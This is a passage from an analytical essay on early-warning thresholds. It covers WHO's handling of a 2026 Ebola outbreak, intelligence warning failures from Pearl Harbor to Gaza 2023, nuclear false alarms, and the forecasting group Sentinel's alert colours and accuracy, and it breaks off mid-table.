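| 9 March | Beni, North Kivu, Congo | One suspected Ebola case | No published result |
| 10 March | Bulape, Kasaï, Congo | One death, others in the village ill | Ebola test negative, according to unofficial reports |
| 30 March | Mpanda, Burundi | 35 people ill, five dead | Negative for Ebola and more than 200 other pathogens |
| 22 April | Kapoeta East, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola, Marburg, yellow fever and Rift Valley fever |

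In each case the authorities investigated, and no one publicly reported a cause. Bhadelia and colleagues point out that the region often has clusters that nobody diagnoses. They do not claim that any of the four belonged to the Ituri outbreak, and Kasaï is far from it. At the start, the Ituri outbreak was unusual only because the number of cases kept growing.

Raising a full alarm for every such cluster would have produced mostly false alarms. When the standard test came back negative, staff could have taken the much smaller step of sending samples from patients with these symptoms to a laboratory that could test for the whole Ebola family. The Kinshasa laboratory found the virus in eight of the first 13 samples it analysed. According to Bhadelia and colleagues, the samples that tested negative at Bunia's provincial laboratory dated from 5 May. Had staff sent them on to Kinshasa straight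 away, confirmation might have come about a week sooner. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) argues that sample transport, trained staff and fast results matter as much as the tests.

The Director-General declared an emergency within two days of the result. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) cites as reasons the high share of positive samples and two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within 24 hours of each other, in travellers with no apparent link. Both suggested that many more people were infected than had been counted. Two unconnected patients from a small outbreak would be unlikely to travel to the same foreign city at once. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment for this virus. The Director-General judged that the event did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency.

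The rapid declaration did not contain the outbreak. Congo had 1,094 confirmed cases by 22 June and 12,021 by 24 November, according to the health authorities' figures in Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026). Eight days later the total was 12,550, an average of 66 new cases a day. By then, WHO reports, the virus had reached 69 health zones in eight provinces and was still spreading in 44 of them. Health workers were following up 79–84% of patients' contacts each week, short of the 95% target. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases by early July, and a doctor who had worked in Ituri fell ill on his return to France. The titles of WHO's notices from October and November also name Kenya and Nigeria.

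WHO renewed the emergency on 18 November. WHO and Africa CDC estimate that the response across the continent will cost $1.58 billion between November 2026 and May 2027. Conflict, displacement and poor access to health care have slowed the response, and Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026) also reports delays from violence. Of the four emergencies in the table, this one had the shortest wait between first report and declaration, so a lower declaration threshold would have saved very little time. The delay before the declaration was in detecting the outbreak, and the response afterwards was too weak for the conditions it faced.

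### Why a government might keep quiet

A country that reports an outbreak can lose exports and tourists within days, even if the outbreak turns out to be small. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries restricted its food exports and tourists stayed away. Peru's losses are often put at $770 million. In November 2021 South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and many governments banned flights from southern Africa within a few days. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill at sequencing viruses.

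The cost-loss rule shows how far a country's interest in reporting can differ from the world's. Suppose that reporting a cluster would cost a country $500 million in trade and tourism. If the cluster is the start of a pandemic, an early report would prevent $20 billion of losses worldwide, including $1 billion for the country itself. The report is worthwhile for the world once the chance of a pandemic passes 2.5%, but for the country alone only once it passes 50%. The four-question rule in effect holds governments to the lower threshold, but it doesn't compensate them for reports that are against their own financial interest.

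Event-based scanning gives governments less reason to hide outbreaks. If ProMED or EIOS is likely to find the outbreak anyway, a government that stays silent may suffer the trade losses a week later and look dishonest as well. This works best where there is a local press to scan. An outbreak can still stay hidden for some time where the government controls the newspapers or a district has none.

WHO also tries to make reporting an outbreak less damaging for a country by advising others not to overreact. In its 2026 declaration, it told them not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, arguing that such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings. Governments often ignore this advice. The Stocking panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures beyond its recommendations during the West African epidemic. WHO can publish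 its objections, but it cannot fine countries that ban flights or compensate the countries affected.

### One switch or several levels

The people who advise on declarations also consider these losses. During an earlier Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo, the emergency committee three times declined to recommend a declaration. In June 2019 its acting chair explained that the committee saw little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. The Director-General declared an emergency the next month, after a case in the city of Goma.

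A yes-or-no declaration makes this caution more likely because one decision can trigger several consequences. It can bring money and expert advice, which would be worth having at a fairly low probability of disaster, but also travel bans, which are worth risking only at a much higher probability. A committee that can choose only yes or no will tend to set its threshold by the most harmful consequence. The graded alerts discussed earlier solve this by giving less harmful actions their own, lower level. The Stocking panel recommended an intermediate level for this reason, and the United States later proposed one among the amendments that WHO's *Reference document* (2023) presents alongside expert reviewers' comments.

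Part of the case against an intermediate alert level is that governments might misread it. They might treat it as permission to wait, since the event is officially not yet an emergency, or they might ban travel at the first sign of any level. The Omicron travel bans came without any new WHO declaration, which suggests that countries respond to the news itself. If so, an intermediate level would not protect a country that reports an outbreak from bans, but a full declaration would also do less extra damage than committees fear, and they could recommend one sooner. Adding levels also doesn't prevent confusion if the scale measures the wrong thing. The six influenza phases used in 2009 misled people because they graded how widely the virus had spread, not how severe it was. WHO has since moved to four broad phases for influenza and told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments.

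In 2021, a review committee on COVID-19 suggested that WHO publish notices about events that fell short of an emergency and state what countries should do. Governments adopted neither these notices nor an intermediate level in the 2024 amendments. They instead added a new top level, which may help with the problem of March 2020, when many countries waited for the word "pandemic". The new level does not help a committee that hesitates over the first declaration, and it could make matters worse if governments start to take an ordinary international emergency less seriously. The 2026 outbreak is an early test of the new scale, but the conflict in Ituri makes it hard to tell whether countries have held back help because only the first level was declared.

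## Intelligence warning: indicators, deception and confirmation

Analysts who watch for a military attack face an opponent who can conceal real preparations, stage false ones, and change plans on learning that the other side has noticed. A government may hide a disease outbreak from the people watching for it, but the virus itself does not deceive them.

### Listing what an enemy must do

Warning analysts usually list the steps an enemy would have to take before attacking, watch for them, and judge whether the ones that appear mean an attack is coming. Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in this work for the US government from 1949 to 1980, described the method in a classified handbook in the early 1970s. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), the shortened public version, calls each step on the list an indicator and any evidence that the enemy is taking it an indication.

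To attack, every army has to supply its troops for combat, move them or put them on alert, and give the order. Analysts list these steps as warning indicators and add what they know of a particular country's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. American agencies began writing such lists in about 1948 and revised the Soviet ones after watching the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

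A team can't just count indicators and warn when the total passes a threshold. Even a major mobilisation triggers only a small share of the indicators on a long list, observers see only some of those, and the last steps before an attack are the hardest to detect in time. Agencies once sorted indicators by how long before an attack they should appear, but this proved misleading. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in May. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had to give it back.

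Grabo recommends looking for patterns by ordering reports by when the events happened, not when the reports arrived. Preparations that seemed unrelated may then turn out to have started in the same week. She also advises analysts to treat the preparations they can see as a minimum. A conventional military analyst waits for proof that each unit has mobilised, while a warning analyst who sees two units draw ammunition assumes that others probably have too. In 1962, for example, the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and whole missile regiments to Cuba without even a rumour of the move reaching the West from inside the Soviet Union.

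Finally, the analyst has to judge what the evidence means. Grabo suggests asking whether the enemy's leaders are committed to the goal, whether force could achieve it, whether their forces are large enough, whether the political options have run out, and whether the leaders find the risk tolerable. If every answer is yes, an attack is likely.

Researchers have also tried to quantify such evidence by taking the reports available before the discovery of the Cuban missiles and adjusting the odds after each one, according to how much better it fitted one explanation than another. The odds were more than 3 to 1 against missiles in mid-September and were even by the end of the first week of October, a week before the discovery. Under the cost-loss rule, even odds would have justified almost any precaution. But the exercise makes the method look better than it is, because people who know the outcome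 can pick out the relevant reports more easily.

The timing of an attack is much harder to predict than the attack itself. In the autumn of 1969 American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plain of Jars in Laos and forecast an offensive for eight weeks in a row. They then dropped the forecast, although they still believed it, because readers had begun to question it. They renewed the warning in mid-January, and the offensive came a month later. They might have kept their readers' trust if they had forecast an attack by the end of the dry season in May.

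### Pearl Harbor and the noise

The field's best-known account of failure is *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the Japanese attack. She used "signal" more narrowly than outbreak monitors do, to mean a clue that pointed to the real attack, and "noise" to mean everything that pointed elsewhere. According to Wohlstetter, the clues were scattered among several government agencies. Some got lost among signs of a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia, bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed them.

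Noise only partly explains the surprise at Pearl Harbor. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) notes that Washington had decoded orders telling Japanese agents in Hawaii to report exactly where ships lay in the harbour, and never told the commanders there. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book attributes the surprise to a "poverty of expectations", meaning that officials were preoccupied with a few familiar dangers. Their expectations influenced which clues they missed among the noise.

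The last hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor shows how a demand for confirmation can use up the time a warning provides. The destroyer USS Ward sank a Japanese midget submarine at the harbour entrance at about 6:45 a.m. on 7 December 1941 and reported it at 6:53. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* (2016), busy telephone lines and repeated requests for the ship to confirm its report slowed the message. Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, heard of it at 7:35, and the air attack began at 7:55. The National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* notes that the fleet's duty officer chose to verify the report rather than sound a general alarm.

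The U.S. Navy says that none of the many submarine reports in the 12 months before the attack on Pearl Harbor was ever confirmed. Admiral Bloch, who commanded the local naval district, considered whether the latest contact might be the start of an attack but dismissed the idea because of the earlier ones, according to a report printed by the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack. He was using the base rate, which is usually sensible, but this time a warship had fired on a target, which was new, so the earlier false alarms were a poor guide.

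Soon after 7 a.m., army radar operators at Opana picked up a large group of approaching aircraft, and an officer assumed they were American bombers due from California. The navy's report from the Ward and the army's radar contact came from different kinds of sensor within about ten minutes of each other, so each could have confirmed the other, but neither service put them together. An alarm at 7:05 could not have got the battleships to sea in time, but crews could have manned their guns and closed watertight doors. The attack killed 2,403 Americans, including 68 civilians.

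### Whether failures can be eliminated

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argues that no reform of intelligence agencies can prevent intelligence failures.

1. The evidence before an attack is ambiguous.
2. People interpret ambiguous evidence according to what they already believe, and leaders have little time to study it.
3. Leaders often hear a correct warning and reject it.
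4. Reforms fade, or they correct one kind of error by causing another.
5. Therefore some warning failures will always happen.

The evidence is sometimes fairly clear. Grabo lists Korea in 1950, Suez and Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 as cases where analysts had plenty of indications but too many people would not believe them. This weakens the first premise but strengthens the next two. She also says that in a crisis, often only a minority in each agency has judged correctly, so a majority vote among experts does not solve the problem.

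Analysts can reduce the influence of their beliefs by estimating how likely each piece of evidence would be under every hypothesis, including the ones they doubt. Grabo thinks this helps, mainly because it makes people examine the evidence and explain their disagreements. But an analyst who dislikes the resulting odds can still go back and change the estimates.

Reforms tend to fade. After a surprise, Grabo writes, agencies treat every indication seriously for a while and then lose interest. They can also overcorrect. Officials who had been surprised by the invasion of Czechoslovakia worried for months that Romania would be next, though there was almost no Soviet build-up on its border. Betts sees similar problems with popular remedies such as worst-case analysis and devil's advocates. A team that always assumes the worst will issue many false alarms, and people soon discount a colleague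 whose job is to disagree. After 1973, Israel set up a unit to challenge its own intelligence assessments, and the unit still existed when Hamas attacked in 2023.

Better evidence can reduce both misses and false alarms, as satellite photographs of troops have done. Betts's conclusion that "some failures will always happen" is also compatible with having far fewer of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings range from full success to complete failure, so a warning that is late or reaches only some of the right people still has value. The editor's note to a CIA paper by Davis (2003) treats strategic warning as a skill that analysts can keep improving. Betts did not deny this. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007), his later book advises reformers to make small changes, because improving one function of intelligence tends to damage others.

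### Israel in 1973

In the spring of 1973 Egypt appeared to be preparing to cross the Suez Canal and attack Israeli forces in the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured from Egypt in 1967. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, took the threat more seriously. Israel went on alert and called up some reservists, at a cost usually estimated at $10 million or more, but no attack came.

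Egypt meanwhile held repeated exercises near the canal. The Egyptian chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, wrote that Egypt had called up reservists and sent them home 22 times before the war. When another large exercise began on 1 October, a junior Israeli intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, warned that it could be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass on the warning. By 5 October, Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria, and photographs showed an unprecedented build-up. That day military intelligence described the preparations in detail but still concluded that an attack was unlikely.

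Before dawn on 6 October, Israel learned from Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to President Sadat who was spying for Israel, that war would start that day. Israel's leaders ordered a large mobilisation in the morning. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m., some four hours earlier than Marwan had said, while most reservists were still far from the front. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

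Many people read this as a cry-wolf failure. Betts reports, from the scholar Michael Handel, that Elazar lost credibility when no attack came in May, and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Sadat's memoirs quote Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, as explaining that Sadat had already made him mobilise twice, at $10 million a time, and he did not believe it the third time. The quotation needs some caution because it comes from the enemy leader who had fooled him.

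Other historians blame a fixed assumption that Israelis came to call "the conception". Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could hit air bases deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The belief rested on good sources and was correct until late 1972, when Sadat decided on a limited war without waiting for the weapons. The official Israeli inquiry, the Agranat Commission, put much of the blame on the conception. In a footnote to his article, Betts likewise attributes the failure largely to people who disregarded warning signs because finished intelligence reports said that war was improbable.

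The historians who blame the conception seem to have the stronger case. If weariness had been the main cause, we would expect leaders to have dismissed a warning. But their intelligence service told them until the last morning that the danger was low, and they began mobilising within hours of receiving a clear warning. American analysts, whose country had not mobilised in May, made the same mistake. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes the American post-mortem, which called their analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". However, the analysts relied partly on Israeli judgements, so their error is not fully independent evidence.

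The false alarm in May still did harm because it made the conception look right. Zeira had correctly predicted that there would be no war, so he gained authority at Elazar's expense. One quiet spring was weak evidence about which of them understood Egypt better, just as two quiet days were weak evidence against the boy who warned of a 5% chance of a wolf. We can't tell whether Elazar would have won the argument in October if he had kept his standing.

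### How an adversary can spoil a threshold

Sadat later claimed that he had never meant to attack in May and had staged the crisis to mislead Israel. Some historians think he considered attacking but postponed it. Either way, an adversary who regularly rehearses an attack can make even a good indicator nearly useless. If troops move up to the canal 22 times for exercises and once for war, the chance that any one movement means war is about 4%.

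Israel might have done well to respond every time anyway. All 23 partial mobilisations would have cost $230 million at $10 million each, which would be worthwhile if being ready for the one real attack prevented more damage than that. Full mobilisation costs much more because it takes many people away from their jobs, and the other side may see it as preparation for an attack. An attacker who can impose these costs with cheap exercises may be able to keep exercising for longer than the defender can afford to keep mobilising.

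An enemy can also plant false reports. For at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that the North would attack on a particular date. Nobody paid special attention to the report for June. Grabo suspects that most of the reports, and perhaps all, came from North Korean or Soviet intelligence.

Deception can also make confirmation misleading. Before Pearl Harbor, the Japanese navy's written war plan accurately described its planned attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia but left out Hawaii, because commanders gave that part of the order orally. A captured copy would have been genuine, and an honest prisoner could have confirmed everything in it. Barton Whaley's study of military surprise, which Grabo summarises, found that deception nearly always worked, even against people who were skilled at it themselves.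 Analysts therefore have to ask whether the enemy could have shaped what their sources report, as well as whether the sources are independent of each other.

Grabo's main defence against deception is to give the most weight to signs that are expensive to fake. States do not usually pay for a very large build-up unless they expect to use it, whereas a denial or a peace proposal costs nothing. In October 1973 the departure of Soviet families should have counted for more than another call-up of reservists, because it had not been a routine part of the exercises. This defence is weaker against an enemy willing to spend a lot on bluffing, as Egypt was.

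An enemy may also call off a real attack because the defender got ready in time. A footnote in *Analysis, War, and Decision* quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's point that the analysts' success would then make their prediction false and discredit them. This is the preparedness paradox. It is harder to resolve for an attack than for a computer bug because the best evidence is in the enemy's files.

### Ukraine in 2022

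Russia gathered around 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrew some of them. A second build-up began that autumn. This time the United States published much of its intelligence, including an estimate in December that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, and later details of pretexts Russia might stage. In late January 2022, reports described blood supplies arriving near the border. This is a good indicator of a planned attack, because an exercise needs little blood and blood does not keep for long.

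On 11 February 2022 the White House said that a Russian invasion of Ukraine could begin before the Winter Olympics ended on the 20th, and press reports named 16 February. Russia did not invade until the 24th. The American warnings were right about the attack and slightly wrong about its timing, as Grabo would have expected. Many American officials were badly wrong about what would follow, thinking that Kyiv could fall within days.

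In early 2022, some governments saw the same Russian troops near Ukraine as the United States did but drew a different conclusion. The head of France's armed forces said afterwards that French intelligence had considered an invasion unlikely because it would cost Russia too much. The invasion did prove costly, but Russia went ahead anyway. As before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, the dispute was about the enemy's intentions, which satellite photographs could not settle. Some doubters also remembered the false American claims in 2003 about weapons in Iraq.

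President Volodymyr Zelensky had a further reason to play down the warnings. He told The Washington Post in August 2022 that if he had told Ukrainians everything in October 2021, the economy would have lost $7 billion a month. At that rate, four months of alarm would have cost about $28 billion before the invasion. However, he could have prepared quietly or raised the alarm only in February, when the evidence was much stronger and the shorter wait would have cost far less. Critics in Ukraine argue that earlier public preparation would have saved many lives in the south.

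The American government had told the world what to look for, so Russia found it harder to pass off the invasion as a response to Ukrainian attacks. But the warnings did not deter Russia. If they had, many people would probably have accused the government of raising a false alarm. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said at the United Nations a week before the invasion that he would gladly accept such criticism.

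### Gaza in 2023

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan, a document of about 40 pages, more than a year before the attack of 7 October 2023. The plan described rockets and drones knocking out cameras and guns along the Gaza border while fighters broke through in large numbers. Officers judged that Hamas could not carry it out. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a day-long Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border through cameras also reported unusual training.

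On the night before the assault, dozens of Hamas members switched on Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. According to the security services, the cards had been activated before without an attack. Senior officers and security officials discussed this and other signs in the early hours. They decided that an exercise was more likely than an attack, and sent a small team south in case of a limited raid. The assault began at about 6:30 a.m. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

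The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, blamed a long-standing belief that Hamas wanted calm and that Israel had deterred it. Hamas had encouraged this belief by staying out of fighting between Israel and another armed group in Gaza in 2022 and May 2023. Earlier false alarms also contributed, because the SIM cards would have seemed more alarming if they had never been active before. As in 1973, the false alarms mattered because they fitted what officials already believed.

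A graded response would have suited that night's evidence. Commanders could have woken the troops on the border and moved a few helicopters south without deciding whether an attack was coming. According to Israeli press accounts, some officials feared that visible steps would show Hamas what Israel could overhear. A source can be worth protecting, but it does little to protect a team that never acts on it for fear of losing it.

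### Nuclear false alarms

Teams that watch for nuclear missiles have much less time. A missile launched from land takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take 10 to 15. A Senate report in October 1980 counted 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way.

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | What officers checked |
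|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A large Soviet attack | A training scenario running on the live warning system | Satellites and radars, which showed nothing |
| 3 and 6 June 1980, United States | Changing numbers of missiles, from two to thousands | A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents | Sensors, which showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | One missile, then four more | Sunlight reflected from clouds into a satellite's sensors | Ground radar, which showed nothing some minutes later |

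During a false alarm in 1979, American fighter planes took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. During another in 1980, bomber crews started their engines. A failing chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos in test messages that normally reported "000" missiles. Both errors arose after the sensor stage. Similarly, a staff mistake, not a detector fault, caused Hawaii's 2018 missile alert.

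In 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer when new Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. He reported a malfunction before radar could confirm anything, though he later said that he had been far from certain. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellites. The first reason relied on an assumption about what a rational enemy would do, the same kind of assumption that misled Israel in 1973. Petrov's assumption was correct, but the outcome alone doesn't show that his method was reliable.

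Under the American safeguard, called dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles should detect an attack before officers treat it as confirmed. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, and ground radars detect the missiles or warheads in flight. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false detection by an infrared sensor but does not affect radar.

Requiring two independent sensors to agree greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose satellites and radars each gave one false alarm a year, at random times, and each alarm lasted ten minutes. The two would overlap about once in 26,000 years. This calculation fails if one fault can affect both. A training scenario can imitate satellite and radar reports together, so officers have to check directly with the sensor sites, as they did in 1979. The false Nevada earthquake alert went out because five stations' readings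 came from only three separate sources, and the same weakness would be far more dangerous in missile warning.

### When to wait for a second source

Satellites detect a launch within about a minute, but radar, the second sensor, can't detect the missiles until they rise above its horizon, which for a land-based missile may take ten minutes or more. That can be a third or more of the flight time, and the president has to be briefed and decide in the time that remains.

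*When is it worth waiting?* Let p be the current probability of an attack, C the cost of acting on a false alarm, and D the extra loss if the attack is real and the team waits for a check. Acting now wastes C if there is no attack, and waiting loses D if there is one. If the check is always right, the team should act at once when

p/(1 − p) > C/D

Suppose a mobilisation costs 10 (C) and would prevent a loss of 1,000 in a real attack, or 900 if it started a day late. A day's delay in a real attack therefore loses 100 (D), so the team should act without waiting once the probability of attack passes about 9%. The ordinary cost-loss threshold is 1%. Between 1% and 9%, the danger is high enough to justify mobilising if the team can't wait, but a day's checking is worth the delay.

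The check can also be wrong. If it misses one real attack in five, a team that waits for it will sometimes stand down just before an attack. In the example, the expected loss from waiting rises from 100 to 278, and the threshold for acting at once falls from 9% to about 3.5%. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* studies a fuller version of this choice, in which an analyst must alert a decision-maker or wait while the situation changes, and applies it to Pearl Harbor.

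A general alarm at Pearl Harbor would have disrupted a Sunday morning, while delay lost nearly everything the alarm could have saved, so the duty officer should have sounded it and checked the Ward's report afterwards. A mistaken nuclear launch, by contrast, would be a catastrophe, so C, the harm from acting on a false alarm, is enormous. D, the harm from waiting, is limited because American submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could still retaliate. A president could therefore wait for the second sensor, and even for the first explosions, without losing the ability to respond.

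Requiring confirmation from a second source causes a miss when that source cannot detect the threat. An attacker might destroy the radars first or use low-flying cruise missiles, which have no large rocket plume for satellites to detect. In 1973 the second source was a set of secret Israeli listening devices in Egypt that could have revealed preparations for war. According to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, Zeira left them off for most of the crisis while Elazar believed they were working, so Elazar was reassured when they produced no warning. A team that relies on a check should know whether it is running and how often it would detect a real attack.

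In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War to criticise military planners who count on an unmistakable warning. An enemy who wants surprise will try to keep the evidence ambiguous until it is too late, so a team that waits for certainty lets the enemy control when the alert comes.

Governments can take small, reversible steps on the basis of one source and wait for a second before taking irreversible ones, as in 1980, when the bomber crews started their engines but stayed on the ground. But the other side may have its own list of indicators. From 1981 the KGB, the Soviet secret service, ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of a planned Western nuclear attack, including lights burning late in government offices and unusual blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was working for Britain, said that his colleagues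 did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. They could have reported a Western precaution taken during a false alarm as another sign.

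## Small teams that watch for global catastrophes

A few private groups watch for global catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Governments have satellites and spies to warn them of an attack, but these groups rely on little more than public information and skilled forecasters. The best documented group is Sentinel, a non-profit whose handful of part-time forecasters publish a weekly brief on global risks.

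### From a proposal to a team

In *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (2022), Linch Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, proposed a much larger organisation. Zhang compared it to a hedge fund that would turn information into probabilities instead of prices. It would employ 50 to 1,000 people, most of whom would collect data, follow the news or write precise questions rather than make forecasts.

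Zhang proposed three kinds of forecasting team. "Cold" teams would review every question once every 3 to 12 months. "Signal" teams would look for news that changed a particular probability, and "hot" teams would then update the overall numbers within 24 hours. If the chance of a disaster passed a predetermined threshold, the centre would alert a trusted funder or a crisis unit. Zhang defined the disaster as a pandemic that had no cure, killed everyone it infected, spread from each patient to more than four others, and had infected over 1,000 people, but did not suggest a threshold probability.

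Zhang also wanted the forecasts to be private by default, partly because some might spread dangerous information. Privacy would spare the public from false alarms too. But outsiders cannot score forecasts they never see, so such a centre would struggle to earn the trust of anyone who did not already know its staff.

The main benefit would be lead time. Zhang argued that if COVID-19 had killed everyone it infected, two or three weeks' notice would have let many people drop their other work to fight it. One commenter replied that the post contained little evidence and asked what useful things people could do with the extra time. The proposal was for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Zhang had already conceded that many of them took COVID-19 seriously early on but few did much to slow it, so one version of the centre would have had its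 own crisis response unit.

Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech proposed a similar unit, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team (ALERT), with reservists, readiness exercises and a budget agreed in advance. According to Sentinel's history of the project, ALERT was meant to be prestigious and well funded, but it never came together. Nuño Sempere, who had co-founded the forecasting group Samotsvety, took up the idea in a smaller and cheaper form, with a first grant of $10,000 in March 2024. The project lost most of ALERT's volunteers in the handover.

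Sempere was motivated partly by disappointment that he and a colleague had not been able to help enough people get out of Ukraine before the Russian invasion. They had predicted the invasion about two weeks ahead and made about $19,000 on prediction markets. Their forecast is weak evidence that private forecasters can predict events earlier than governments, because the White House publicly warned of an invasion at about the same time. Believing that warning still took some skill, since several governments doubted it.

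### From millions of news items to one brief

Sentinel's software searches the news for keywords and passes what it finds to a language model, which emails the forecasters anything that seems urgent. *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024) puts the volume at about two million items a week, roughly three times what WHO screens. The early version overwhelmed the forecasters. The team later found that a cheap model could do the first pass on the discussion site Reddit, leaving the expensive models to examine what remained. As with WHO's screening, the important unknown is how many real signals the filters discard.

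The forecasters then discuss the week's events and estimate probabilities. Each forecast in the brief has a single figure and a range, which appears to run from the lowest individual estimate to the highest. In April 2026, for example, they gave a 14% chance (5% to 25%) that a cyberattack would cause over $15 billion of damage within a year, according to Sempere's *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*.

Some of the ranges are very wide. Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026) gives a 14% chance that Ukraine would control all of Crimea by the end of the year, with a range of 3% to 75%. One reader called the spread "utterly insane". Hiding it would have been worse, though, because 14% alone would have looked like agreement when at least one forecaster thought the event more likely than not.

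The team is only sometimes careful about resolution criteria. In June 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz passed half its pre-war level for a day, but the forecasters did not resolve their question as yes because it required a seven-day average of more than 52 transits. When they forecast the chance of a nuclear detonation in the Middle East a year earlier, a reader had to ask whether a test would count. The team also makes mistakes. Its summary for 16 February 2026 gives a 69% chance of a US strike on Iran before April and a 48% chance before July, which cannot both be right.

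### What the colours mean

In 2024 Sentinel's website labelled its briefs "Risk: Low", including the one that reported WHO's emergency declaration over mpox. The briefs now carry a coloured symbol, and Sentinel says green means the team sees no signals of an incoming global catastrophe over the short term. Sentinel has not published a numerical threshold for moving from green to yellow, and it does not define "short term".

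The colours are public, so we can look for the rule used to assign them. The last column below gives the forecasters' estimated probability that the United States would strike Iran by the end of March 2026, taken from the episode summaries of Sentinel's podcast.

| Brief | Colour | Main event | Chance of a US strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2025 | Yellow | Israel attacks Iran | Not yet asked |
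| 19 January 2026 | Yellow | US threats over Greenland | 34% |
| 26 January | Green | US drops the Greenland threats, sends warships to the Middle East | 66% |
| 2 February | Green | US–Iran tensions continue | 52% |
| 16 February | Green | Second US aircraft carrier sent | 69% |
| 23 February | Green | US build-up continues | 66% |
| 2 March | Yellow | US and Israel attack Iran | Happened |
| 20 April | Yellow | US seizes an Iranian cargo ship | |
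| Late June | Green | Ceasefire renewed | |

The colour does not track the chance of war. A US strike on Iran is not in itself a global catastrophe, so a 66% chance of one is compatible with green. The change to yellow a week later is harder to explain. Suppose the risk of a global catastrophe was 0.1% without a war and 1% with one. A 66% chance of war would then already have put the risk at about 0.7%. To give green on 23 February and yellow on 2 March, the threshold would have had to lie in the narrow gap between 0.7% and 1%. If the forecasters were instead waiting for the war to start, readers learned nothing from the change that was not already in the news.

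The team's timing is defensible. The forecasters had estimated the chance of any strike, and they may have expected a short one. On 23 February they gave a 78% chance that, if a strike came by the end of June, 30 days would pass without another by 3 November. The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran struck back at American allies across the region. This was worse than a limited strike, which gave the team a new reason to raise the level. The team's yellow alert in January also shows that it does not always wait for fighting.

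In late June, Sentinel's brief was green although the Ebola outbreak in Congo, which WHO had declared an international emergency in May, had killed 360 people and was still growing. Green makes sense if yellow is for threats to the whole world, since Ebola spreads too slowly to be an obvious candidate, but readers have to work this out for themselves. One reader of an earlier brief said in a comment on Sentinel's post that they could not tell whether the line "Gray swans: None detected this week" was a joke.

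A written threshold would be hard to apply. In Sentinel's *Israel attacks Iran, US protests continue, China deploys 2 aircraft carriers* (2025), the forecasters put the chance of a nuclear detonation in the Middle East within 12 months at 0.4%, but individual estimates ran from 0.05% to 1%. If the threshold had been 0.5%, the alert colour could have depended on who was on the team that week. Even so, a rough published figure would let readers see when the team departed from it. Like the old American terrorism alert system, the colours also come with no advice on what to do differently at yellow.

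### A score of 0.18

*Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025), a fundraising post by the team's two founders, reports a Brier score of 0.1777 for the team's forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The founders say it is unclear what to compare their score with, because they do not choose questions by difficulty.

The June 2025 brief shows how much this matters. The outcomes of its eight main forecasts are now known.

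| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran makes a large attack on a US base by end of August | 38% | Yes | 0.38 |
| US strikes Iranian soil by end of August | 43% | Yes | 0.32 |
| Iran blocks the Strait of Hormuz or attacks a tanker there by end of August | 32% | No | 0.10 |
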